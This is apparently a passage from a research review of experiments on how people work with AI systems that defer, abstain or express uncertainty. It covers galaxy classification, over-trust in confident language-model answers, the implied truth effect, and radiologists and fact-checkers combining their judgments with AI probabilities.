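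The participants' answers had shifted towards an even split, but they had not become much worse at telling the galaxies apart. In the mostly smooth set, 90% of the galaxies were smooth, but participants called only about 57% smooth. With the balanced group's error rates, they would have called about 67% smooth.

This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, a well-established finding about visual search. When people look for something rare, such as a weapon in airport luggage, they miss a larger share of the targets than when targets are common. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe studies in which making targets rarer was enough to raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. They pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, but show no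 reliable change in their ability to distinguish targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The prevalence effect would have made participants in the galaxy experiment miss more of the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues instead propose a test-taker's effect as the explanation. Students who have answered "C" to several multiple-choice questions in a row may doubt the next "C" because they expect the right answers to be more evenly spread. Participants who expected a mixture of galaxies may similarly have begun to doubt a long run of "smooth".

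As evidence, Pesenti and colleagues examined participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced one, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. But this pattern could arise even if people judged each galaxy independently of their earlier answers. In a mostly smooth set, long runs are more likely than short ones to consist of "smooth" answers, and so to end with a switch to "non-smooth". That switch is usually wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth. Short runs more often end with a switch to "smooth", which is usually right. The analysis, which Pesenti and colleagues call exploratory, therefore gives little support to the test-taker's effect in particular.

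Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. They also review experiments in which people sorting items without feedback began to include more borderline items in a category as it became rarer, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Someone who sees almost nothing but smooth galaxies may likewise start to treat a faint irregularity as structure. This would produce the same errors as the test-taker's effect, so the results of the galaxy experiment fit either explanation.

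The strong reversal in the galaxy experiment may not occur with medical images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the usual prevalence effect when participants received feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells when they received feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. Expertise therefore does not seem to protect people from the prevalence effect.

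### What people infer from a deferral

What participants could infer from a deferral helps explain why the four experiments disagree. In the wildlife study, the note marked the photographs the AI had trouble with but gave no hint about whether they contained an animal, so it could make people more careful without pushing them towards either answer.

Hemmer and colleagues told the informed group that the AI would label some images itself and pass others on, but did not explain why or say how accurate the AI was. Participants could have concluded that their images were hard or that they were well suited to people. Every image they labeled was deferred, so the message did not help them tell which ones needed more care. It is not surprising that it had little effect.

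In the respiratory failure study, clinicians saw a deferral in place of a score, often beside scores for the other diagnoses. A missing score is easy to mistake for a low one, which would explain why clinicians named fewer diseases and missed more treatments. In the galaxy study, every participant read the same message, so the experiment can't show what effect the message had. But the message didn't give the mix of cases, so people had to guess it, and many answered as if the two kinds of case were more evenly balanced than they were.

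This account fits the results, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and ways of choosing cases. A direct test would give similar people the same deferred cases and vary only what they are told about the deferral. One group might be told that the case was difficult for the AI, another that the AI made no prediction about a particular disease, and a third how often deferred cases involve the disease.

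Knowing how common disease is among deferred cases could matter a great deal in screening. When a disease is rare, an AI can confidently clear most healthy people, so the cases it is unsure of are more likely than average to involve disease. In the chest X-rays, about 3% of all cases were collapsed lungs, but the share among deferred cases would be between 12% and 16%. A clinician who took deferral as a sign of health would underestimate the chance of disease, and one who expected half the deferred cases to be diseased would greatly overestimate it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test a warning.

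Changes in behaviour as large as those in these experiments could cancel much of the benefit found with recorded answers. In the intensive care study, the physicians' 10.2-point advantage on the deferred X-rays added 2.1 points to the team's accuracy. If deferral lowered the physicians' accuracy by seven points, the difference in treatment accuracy that Jabbour and colleagues observed, the team's gain would shrink to about 0.7 points. If deferral raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, as in the wildlife study, the gain would be nearly three points. Designers therefore need to measure how accurately people decide deferred cases when they see the actual deferral message and the actual mix of deferred cases.

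## Do people over-trust the answers the AI does give?

When people can overrule the AI, as under selective advice or with a chatbot, team accuracy also depends on how they treat the answers it gives. With any assistant, people may follow wrong answers because the AI sounds sure of them. If the assistant sometimes says "I don't know", people may also assume that its other answers are reliable and check them less. There is good evidence that people follow confident wrong answers, but hardly anyone has tested whether abstaining makes people check less.

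### Confident wrong answers

The clinicians in the respiratory failure study saw numerical scores, and their treatment decisions got worse when most of those scores were wrong. A language model usually answers in fluent prose, with reasons but no confidence figure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from the prose whether the answer is right.

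In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

Participants overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations therefore left out useful information about how reliable their answers were.

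In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without making them better at spotting errors. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. To simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the two happened to agree. In those ratings, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

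However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by always following it. Following a wrong answer is not always over-trust, because someone who knows little about a subject and doesn't look anything up may have no better option than a doubtful answer.

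The size of the overestimate may not carry over to current assistants. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People who expected the accuracy they were used to would have overestimated the models on these questions. Newer models also make fewer mistakes.

Wording has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular degree of certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

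*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied hedging in AI answers. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For one of these three groups, half the answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, half contained an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but". The third saw no hedges.

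First-person hedges made participants less confident in the AI, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain in accuracy to participants following fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges could still help because half the answers were wrong and people who doubted an answer could look elsewhere. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, random hedges would cast doubt on nine right answers for every wrong one, so a real assistant needs to hedge mainly when it is wrong.

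Having an AI answer may discourage people from checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on when people verify chatbot answers, reports that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants with access to AI checked facts less and did worse than those without it. The paper also cites studies in which people using language models were about as accurate on average as people using web search, but ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when the model was wrong.

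### Learning to discount an overconfident AI

People who use the same AI repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. The researchers set the AI to be "right" half the time.

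Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. The table shows how often they judged it correctly.

| The AI's stated confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI was more likely right than wrong only when its reported confidence was above 75%. People who worked with it accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group still judged the AI correctly at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each other group.

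Li and Steyvers model this learning with a formula in which *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the chance of being right that the person gives it:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is the weight they put on its stated confidence. Someone who takes the confidence at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. After each round, both numbers change according to how far the outcome differed from what the person expected. When *c* is 50%, the last term is zero, so *v* depends only on *b*. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 on average. When the AI reported 50% confidence, an average participant would therefore have given it a 65% chance of being right at the start and a 13% chance at the end.

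The conditions were ideal for learning because participants got feedback after every round, and the stated confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge could have scored 97%. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax rules may never find out whether the answer was right, and seldom sees a confidence figure. Li and Steyvers also note that their participants could not check answers independently.

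Another experiment, reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), found that only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. The rate of misuse, meaning reliance on advice participants should have rejected, was 41.3% with the overconfident AI and 28.2% in a comparison group. Practice can correct over-trust, but ordinary use may not provide the right kind of practice.

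### What less checking would cost

Suppose an assistant is asked 1,000 questions, answers all of them, and gets 800 right. Its users check a random 30% of the answers and fix every error among them. They fix 60 of the 200 errors and end with 860 right answers.

A second assistant answers only 700 questions and gets 630 right. It leaves the other 300 to its users, who get 225 (75%) right. The total number of correct answers depends on how many of the assistant's 700 answers the users check.

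| | Right from the AI | Errors fixed | Right from users alone | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, users check 30% | 800 | 60 | 0 | 86.0% |
| Abstains on 300, users check 30% | 630 | 21 | 225 | 87.6% |
| Abstains on 300, users check 10% | 630 | 7 | 225 | 86.2% |
| Abstains on 300, users check none | 630 | 0 | 225 | 85.5% |

If users keep checking answers at the same rate, abstaining on the 300 difficult questions produces 16 more right answers. Users get 225 of these questions right by themselves. The assistant that always answers gets 170 right, and its users' checks raise that to 209. If users check less, they can lose at most 21 right answers, because the abstaining assistant makes only 70 errors and users were catching 30% of them. Abstaining therefore still produces more right answers overall unless the share of answers users check falls from 30% to below about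 7%.

Users could reasonably check less when the assistant abstains on some questions, because a check then finds an error only one time in ten, compared with one in five when the assistant always answers. If they halved their checking to 15%, team accuracy would be about 86.6%, still above the 86.0% reached with the assistant that always answers. Over-trust would mean reducing checks by more than the improvement in the answers justifies.

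The result is more sensitive to users' accuracy on the questions the AI abstains from. If that were 70% instead of 75%, their overall accuracy would be 86.1% with checking unchanged, and a drop in checking to below 29% would be enough to eliminate the advantage.

The example also favors abstention in one respect, because users of the abstaining assistant do more work. They check 210 answers and handle 300 questions themselves, while users of the other assistant only check 300 answers. If the second group used the same time to check 510 answers, they would reach 90.2%, assuming that a check takes no longer than answering a question unaided and that checks never fail. People who can fix every error they check should also be able to get more than 75% of the abstained questions right if they look them all up, so the 75% makes sense only if they guess or give up on some.

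### Does abstaining reduce checking?

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed the decisions of 455 people on eight personal finance questions, each with two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned which answers were right.

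One group got the AI's advice on every question, while the other saw the message "No advice available" on two questions picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers told this second group in the instructions that the AI would advise when its input was "judged to be beneficial". On the last two questions, the AI advised both groups in the same way, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

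The result depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance of the AI's advice was 53.3% if the AI had abstained earlier and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, it was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weighted by the size of the two groups, acceptance was about 64% either way. Abstaining seems to have made those who rated themselves highest more willing to take the AI's advice, but it did not have that effect on people in general.

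Abstention did not raise self-rated experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations significantly more than other people's, so there is little sign that even they found the remaining advice more credible. Wolczynski and colleagues propose that a lighter mental load made these experts more receptive. The experts rated the burden of dealing with the advice at 2.1 on a five-point scale when the AI sometimes abstained, compared with 2.6 when it always advised. But the researchers estimate that this explains only 2.3 points of the rise of about 15.

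The experiment can't show whether an AI's abstaining leads people to miss errors in the answers it does give. It measured whether people accepted advice, and someone can accept advice after checking it carefully. All the advice was sound, so there were no errors to catch. Researchers could test this by planting the same wrong answers in an assistant that always answers and one that sometimes abstains, then recording how often people look at another source. They could track clicks on the sources linked in the AI's answers, as Kim and colleagues did.

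In breast screening, the German radiologists still found some cancers among exams the AI had tagged as normal, but this doesn't show whether they looked less carefully than they would have without the tag.

### The implied truth effect

Research on fake news provides better evidence of a similar effect. When fact-checkers put warnings on some false headlines, readers may conclude that the unmarked ones have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) shows that readers can reach this conclusion through sound reasoning.

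Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are true and 50 are false. Fact-checkers examine a random 25 of each and mark the false ones, leaving 50 true and 25 false headlines unmarked. A reader who knows this should think an unmarked headline 67% likely to be true, up from 50%. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference was "perfectly rational". If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 headlines they found to be true, the likelihood for an unmarked headline returns to 50%.

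In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Some saw no warnings, while others saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half the false headlines. People who saw no warnings gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Those who saw warnings gave labeled false headlines an average of 0.187 and unlabeled ones 0.229. The increase for unlabeled false headlines was statistically significant but tiny.

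In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The experiment marked 12 of the 16 false headlines with a red "FALSE" stamp, which was much harder to overlook. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines.

| False headlines people would consider sharing | Stamped "FALSE" | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps | n/a | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
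| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of participants said they thought the unmarked ones had been checked and verified. That share fell to 16.0% when true headlines had stamps too. In both experiments, warnings affected unmarked headlines roughly a third as much as they affected the headlines that carried them.

The warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall in the second experiment. People would have shared about 21% of false headlines, averaged over marked and unmarked ones, compared with 29.8% without stamps. Pennycook and colleagues calculate that warnings would increase the spread of false headlines if fact-checkers marked fewer than about a third of them. They add that the effect might be smaller if readers knew that most headlines go unchecked.

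People were also right to trust the unmarked headlines more. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines in the group without stamps. But people's greater trust extended to the four false ones. An assistant that abstains could create the same situation. As the answers it does give become more reliable, people have good reason to trust them more, and the remaining errors become harder to catch.

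The effect could in one respect be stronger for an assistant that abstains below a confidence threshold, because it has assessed every answer it gives, whereas an unmarked headline may not have been checked. If users know this, doubt about whether an answer was checked won't limit their trust. Marking verified items, the remedy for headlines, therefore doesn't transfer directly, since giving an answer already implies approval. A designer could instead show a calibrated confidence figure with each answer, so that users know which ones only just passed the threshold.

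The comparison is weaker in other respects. Fact-checkers judge other people's headlines, whereas an assistant that abstains reveals its own limits. That could lower trust in all its answers, and acceptance did fall slightly among most of Wolczynski and colleagues' participants. A warning also leaves the false headline visible, while abstention withholds the doubtful answer. Pennycook and colleagues measured belief and willingness to share, so their results don't show whether people would have checked the unmarked headlines less.

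Studies disagree on whether labelling some items changes how people judge the unlabelled ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. According to the same paper, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested labels on AI-generated headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. The labels in both studies showed how something was made, not whether it was true, so they resemble abstention less closely than fact-checkers' warnings do.

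### Rejecting right answers

People also reject AI answers they should accept, which can do as much harm as following wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured both errors in the same question-answering task. Under-reliance, the failure to take good advice, was about 41%, while over-reliance on bad advice was about 35%. Experience with using AI to check facts made little difference, as regular users had under-reliance of 47% and over-reliance of 30%.

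The self-rated experts in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment often rejected sound advice. When their first choice was one of the worse options, experts who always received advice switched to the AI's recommendation 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later, although this decline was only marginally significant. Among experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Abstaining may therefore help confident users by keeping them willing to take advice, which would be a benefit as long as the answers the AI still gives are good.

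The checking example assumed that users never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose users of the abstaining assistant replaced a tenth of its 630 right answers with their own and were right on 75% of those. They would lose about 16 right answers, slightly more than the 14 they would lose by cutting their checks from 30% to 10%.

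## Should the AI show its guess on cases it is unsure of?

An AI that defers a case usually still has a best guess about it. A program that gives a scan a 60% chance of showing disease could pass the scan to a radiologist with or without that estimate. In experiments, seeing an unsure AI's output has made almost no difference to fact-checkers' accuracy and has made radiologists less accurate, although in theory people should do at least as well with the extra information as without it.

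### Why an extra guess ought to be harmless

The argument for showing the guess is that people can always ignore it. Suppose a doctor knows how reliable her own judgment and the AI's are, and how far they rest on the same evidence, and weighs them correctly. She will change her answer only when the evidence as a whole favours a different one. Some of those changes will be mistakes, but at least as many will be corrections, so seeing the guess cannot lower her accuracy on average. This requires the guess to be labelled honestly, with calibrated confidence.

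For example, suppose half of a group of patients are ill. After talking to one of them, the doctor puts the chance of illness at 55%. A program that has only the patient's blood test puts it at 30%. If the conversation and the blood test are independent sources of evidence, the doctor should multiply the odds:

(55 / 45) × (30 / 70) ≈ 0.52

Odds of 0.52 to 1 equal a 34% chance of illness, so she should switch her answer to "healthy". If she had been 90% sure of illness after the conversation, the combined chance would be 79%, and she should keep her answer.

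People can depart from this ideal in several ways. One is anchoring, which means settling on an initial impression and not exploring alternatives. Someone who sees the AI's guess first may look mainly for signs that it is right.

People may also put in less effort when they can see the AI's guess. This can lower accuracy even for someone who reasons perfectly, because they may value the time saved more than a few extra right answers.

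The third problem is the double-counting of shared evidence in Amin and colleagues' model. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist and a program look at the same X-ray, notice the same shadow, and each put the chance of disease at 40%. The program's opinion adds nothing new, so the chance is still 40% and "no disease" is the better answer. The shadow has already raised the odds of disease sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9. But if the radiologist treats the program's opinion as new evidence, she will raise them sixfold again, to 36:9, or an 80% chance. She will then switch her answer to "disease," which is wrong 60% of the time.

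Double-counting does less harm when the program is confident. If the radiologist and the program both put the chance of disease at 2%, counting the X-ray twice lowers the estimate to about 0.4%, but the answer stays the same. The risk is greatest on the uncertain cases that an AI would defer.

### Fact-checkers and an unsure AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested whether showing the guess helps. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and about 65% of the statements were. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and were told after each statement whether it was true. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, without internet access. The researchers recalibrated its probabilities and checked that participants understood the probabilities.

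In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used their answers to estimate a curve, V(x), which is people's accuracy on statements to which the AI gives a probability *x* of being true. The AI alone would answer "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below. Its accuracy at each *x* is therefore the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, written max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The AI should keep a statement when

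max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > V(*x*)

and otherwise defer it. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and the AI 81%. The two curves crossed at 33% and 69%, so the AI should defer statements between those values, which were about 45% of the total.

Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never score below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because they could get that score by copying the AI's answer. People scored below it on the AI's confident answers, so they gave those answers too little weight.

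The shape of the curve also indicates whether people should see the exact probability. Suppose the AI gives half the deferred statements a 40% chance of being true and the other half 60%. If people see these numbers, their accuracy is the average of V(40%) and V(60%). If they learn only that half the statements are true, their accuracy is V(50%). Showing the numbers is better if the curve bends upwards, because the average of the two outer points is then higher than the middle one. The estimated curve bent upwards but was nearly flat across the deferred range. The researchers therefore predicted that showing the exact probability would add only 0.3 percentage points to team accuracy.

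In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five designs.

| Statements the AI decides | What people see on the rest | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 33% or above 69% | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| Probability below 40% or above 67% | Only that 57% of the deferred statements are true | 74.7% |
| None | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
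| None | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| None | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%, less than either design with deferral. Showing the AI's guess on the deferred statements added 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. But even without the guess, people knew what share of the deferred statements were true, whereas the participants who classified galaxies in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment had no such information about their images.

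Showing the probability helped much more when people had to decide every statement. It then raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, because people also saw the AI's confident answers. A three-level signal worked just as well as the exact probability. But under both designs, people did slightly worse than the AI alone.

The predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the results for all five designs. They were based on the assumption that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, which was not quite true. People working without AI scored 68.9% rather than the predicted 67.3%, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

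### Less effort and too much self-confidence

Seeing the AI's probabilities slightly reduced people's effort. When people judged every statement, they reported using outside sources on 63% of statements if they saw the AI's probability and 69% if they didn't. They spent about 45 seconds on each statement with the probability and 48 seconds without it.

The reduction in effort came mostly on statements the AI was confident about. When the AI gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true, people spent seven seconds less on it than they did without AI. When the probability was between 25% and 75%, they spent only one second less, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the quality of people's own judgment hardly changed. Lost effort is therefore a weak reason to hide the AI's guess when it is unsure, at least in this task, and a better reason to let the AI decide the cases it is confident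 about.

Participants also relied too little on the AI, whereas anchoring would have made them rely on it too much. They may have underrated the AI or overrated themselves. To tell which, the researchers estimated how strongly each person's final probability responded to their own information and to the AI's, and compared this with the ideal response. Correcting participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their underrating of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

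The raw answers also suggest overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The breakdown is less certain, because the researchers did not plan it in advance and had to assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

A better way of combining people's judgments with the AI's would have helped little in this experiment. The researchers calculated that the best statistical combination of people's stated probabilities and the AI's would have scored 75.3%, only 0.4 percentage points more than deferral with the guess shown.

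### Radiologists and an unsure AI

An experiment with professional radiologists gave a less favourable result. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. In some conditions, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each disease, or both. The researchers scored the radiologists against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

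Some of the radiologists read the same patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. Others read each patient first without the AI and then with it. This let the researchers compare the same person's judgment of the same X-ray with and without help.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's history did make them more accurate. The AI used only the X-ray and did not have this information.

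Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors best explained these results. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two opinions as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray. The researchers prove that underweighting the AI would not by itself make its help harmful. Treating the opinions as independent can make it harmful, as in the example of the shadow counted twice. They conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone, and that a radiologist should rarely see the AI's prediction while deciding.

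The difference in overlap may explain why an unsure AI reduced radiologists' accuracy but not fact-checkers'. GPT-4o had no internet access, while the fact-checkers could search the web. After accounting for whether a statement was true, the correlation between their judgments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, so treating the two as independent was nearly correct. In the wildlife study, volunteers looked at the same photographs as the AI and became less accurate when they saw its prediction. But the radiologists and fact-checkers also differed in expertise and task, so this comparison can't prove that overlap was the cause.

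In the interview *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. The second approach could produce an AI that is less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

### Evidence without the AI's verdict

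The AI can also help on deferred cases without showing its guess. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of help at Google DeepMind. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot. A fact-checking AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

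The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A majority vote of people recruited online, working without the AI, was right on 80.6%. When the AI deferred to people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the team was right on 89.3% of all the sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

The researchers then showed separate groups of about 70 people different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual participants' accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences.

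| Help shown | All deferred sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the others in its row.)

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the verdict was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, even though they had read warnings that it could be incorrect. Showing the AI's low confidence next to its verdict did not prevent this harm, and neither did paying people a bonus for accuracy. People gained most where the AI was already right, as they did with the two suggested answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

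Quotations may work because they save people time searching without telling them what to conclude. They can also be accurate and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference. Neither did a "debate" in which people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Many participants may have ignored the debate because it had about twice as much text as any other version.

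These results seem to conflict with the other fact-checking experiment, in which showing a guess the AI was unsure of did no harm. One possible reason is the form of the guess. A 55% chance of being true barely favours either answer, whereas "accurate" followed by several sentences of reasons strongly favours one. Jain and colleagues' AI also searched the web, as its human partners did, so the two were more likely to rely on the same evidence.

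Jain and colleagues measured how much the quotations added to team accuracy by collecting more answers from people who saw them and taking the majority vote. The team scored 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But participants from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the two-point gain may have come from practice. In a later round, people without help had become much better at the task, and the team scored 90.3% with no assistance. Quotations then made no significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

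The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure team accuracy, so the reported gain from deferral is probably slightly too large. This matters less for the comparison between kinds of help, because every group judged the same sentences.

### Training an AI to guide

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, train an AI to write text that helps a person decide, whereas most AI systems learn to give answers and a designer then decides how much of the output to show. They object to deferral because it leaves people without help on cases that are often the hardest. They also worry that people will anchor on the AI's decisions when it makes them. In their approach, called learning to guide, the AI describes the relevant features of each case and a person always makes the decision.

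Their method, SLOG, starts with a model that can already write reports on images. The researchers collect a small set of decisions that people made after reading such reports, marked right or wrong. They use these to train a second model to predict whether a given report will lead to a right decision. Finally, they adjust the report-writing model to reduce

loss = (error in reproducing real reports) − *λ* × (predicted quality of the decision)

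where *λ* sets how much weight the decision gets. The first term keeps the model from drifting into text that pleases the second model but doesn't describe the image.

Banerjee and colleagues tested SLOG on chest X-rays, mostly with a program standing in for the doctor. They also asked a lung specialist with three years' experience to assess 55 cases using SLOG's reports and reports from a similar model trained without the decision term. The specialist did not know which model had written which report. Each case had 14 possible labels, and 100 labels applied across the 55 cases. The specialist found more disease with SLOG's reports, correctly identifying 46 of the 100 labels compared with 36 using the other reports, but also raised more false alarms, wrongly applying 143 labels compared with 108.

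The experiment included only one doctor, which is too few to show how doctors in general would respond. It compared two kinds of guidance but didn't test either against showing the doctor a verdict or giving no help, so it can't show that guidance is better than those alternatives. The later system described in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) has not yet been tested in a larger user study.

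Learning to guide can still allow automation bias, although Banerjee and colleagues argue that it prevents this because a person makes every decision. A doctor can follow a wrong description just as they can follow a wrong diagnosis, and a report that mentions "signs of pneumonia" comes close to giving a verdict. To keep the time savings of deferral, a designer could let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and write guidance only for the rest.

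### Using the guess without showing it

Another way to avoid influencing people is to count the AI's guess as a vote that they never see. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call their version the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

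The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. On average, the tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than one person who saw the AI's advice. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 points in one.

The tree did better overall because people with advice usually kept their own answers, even when the AI was right. When they had initially disagreed with a correct AI answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree did worse. People with advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The AI was right on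 77% of all cases, so the tree gained more from those cases than it lost on the rest.

Deferred cases are less favourable to the tree. In a yes-or-no task, let *h* be each person's chance of being right and *a* the AI's. If all their errors are independent, Berger and colleagues' formula for the tree's accuracy simplifies to

*h* + *h*(1 − *h*)(2*a* − 1)

The second term is the tree's gain over one person working alone. With *h* at 70% and *a* at 77%, the gain is 11.3 points. If the AI is right on only 60% of the cases it defers, the gain falls to 4.2 points, and the AI and the first person disagree on 46% of those cases, which then need a second person. If the AI is right only half the time, there is no gain.

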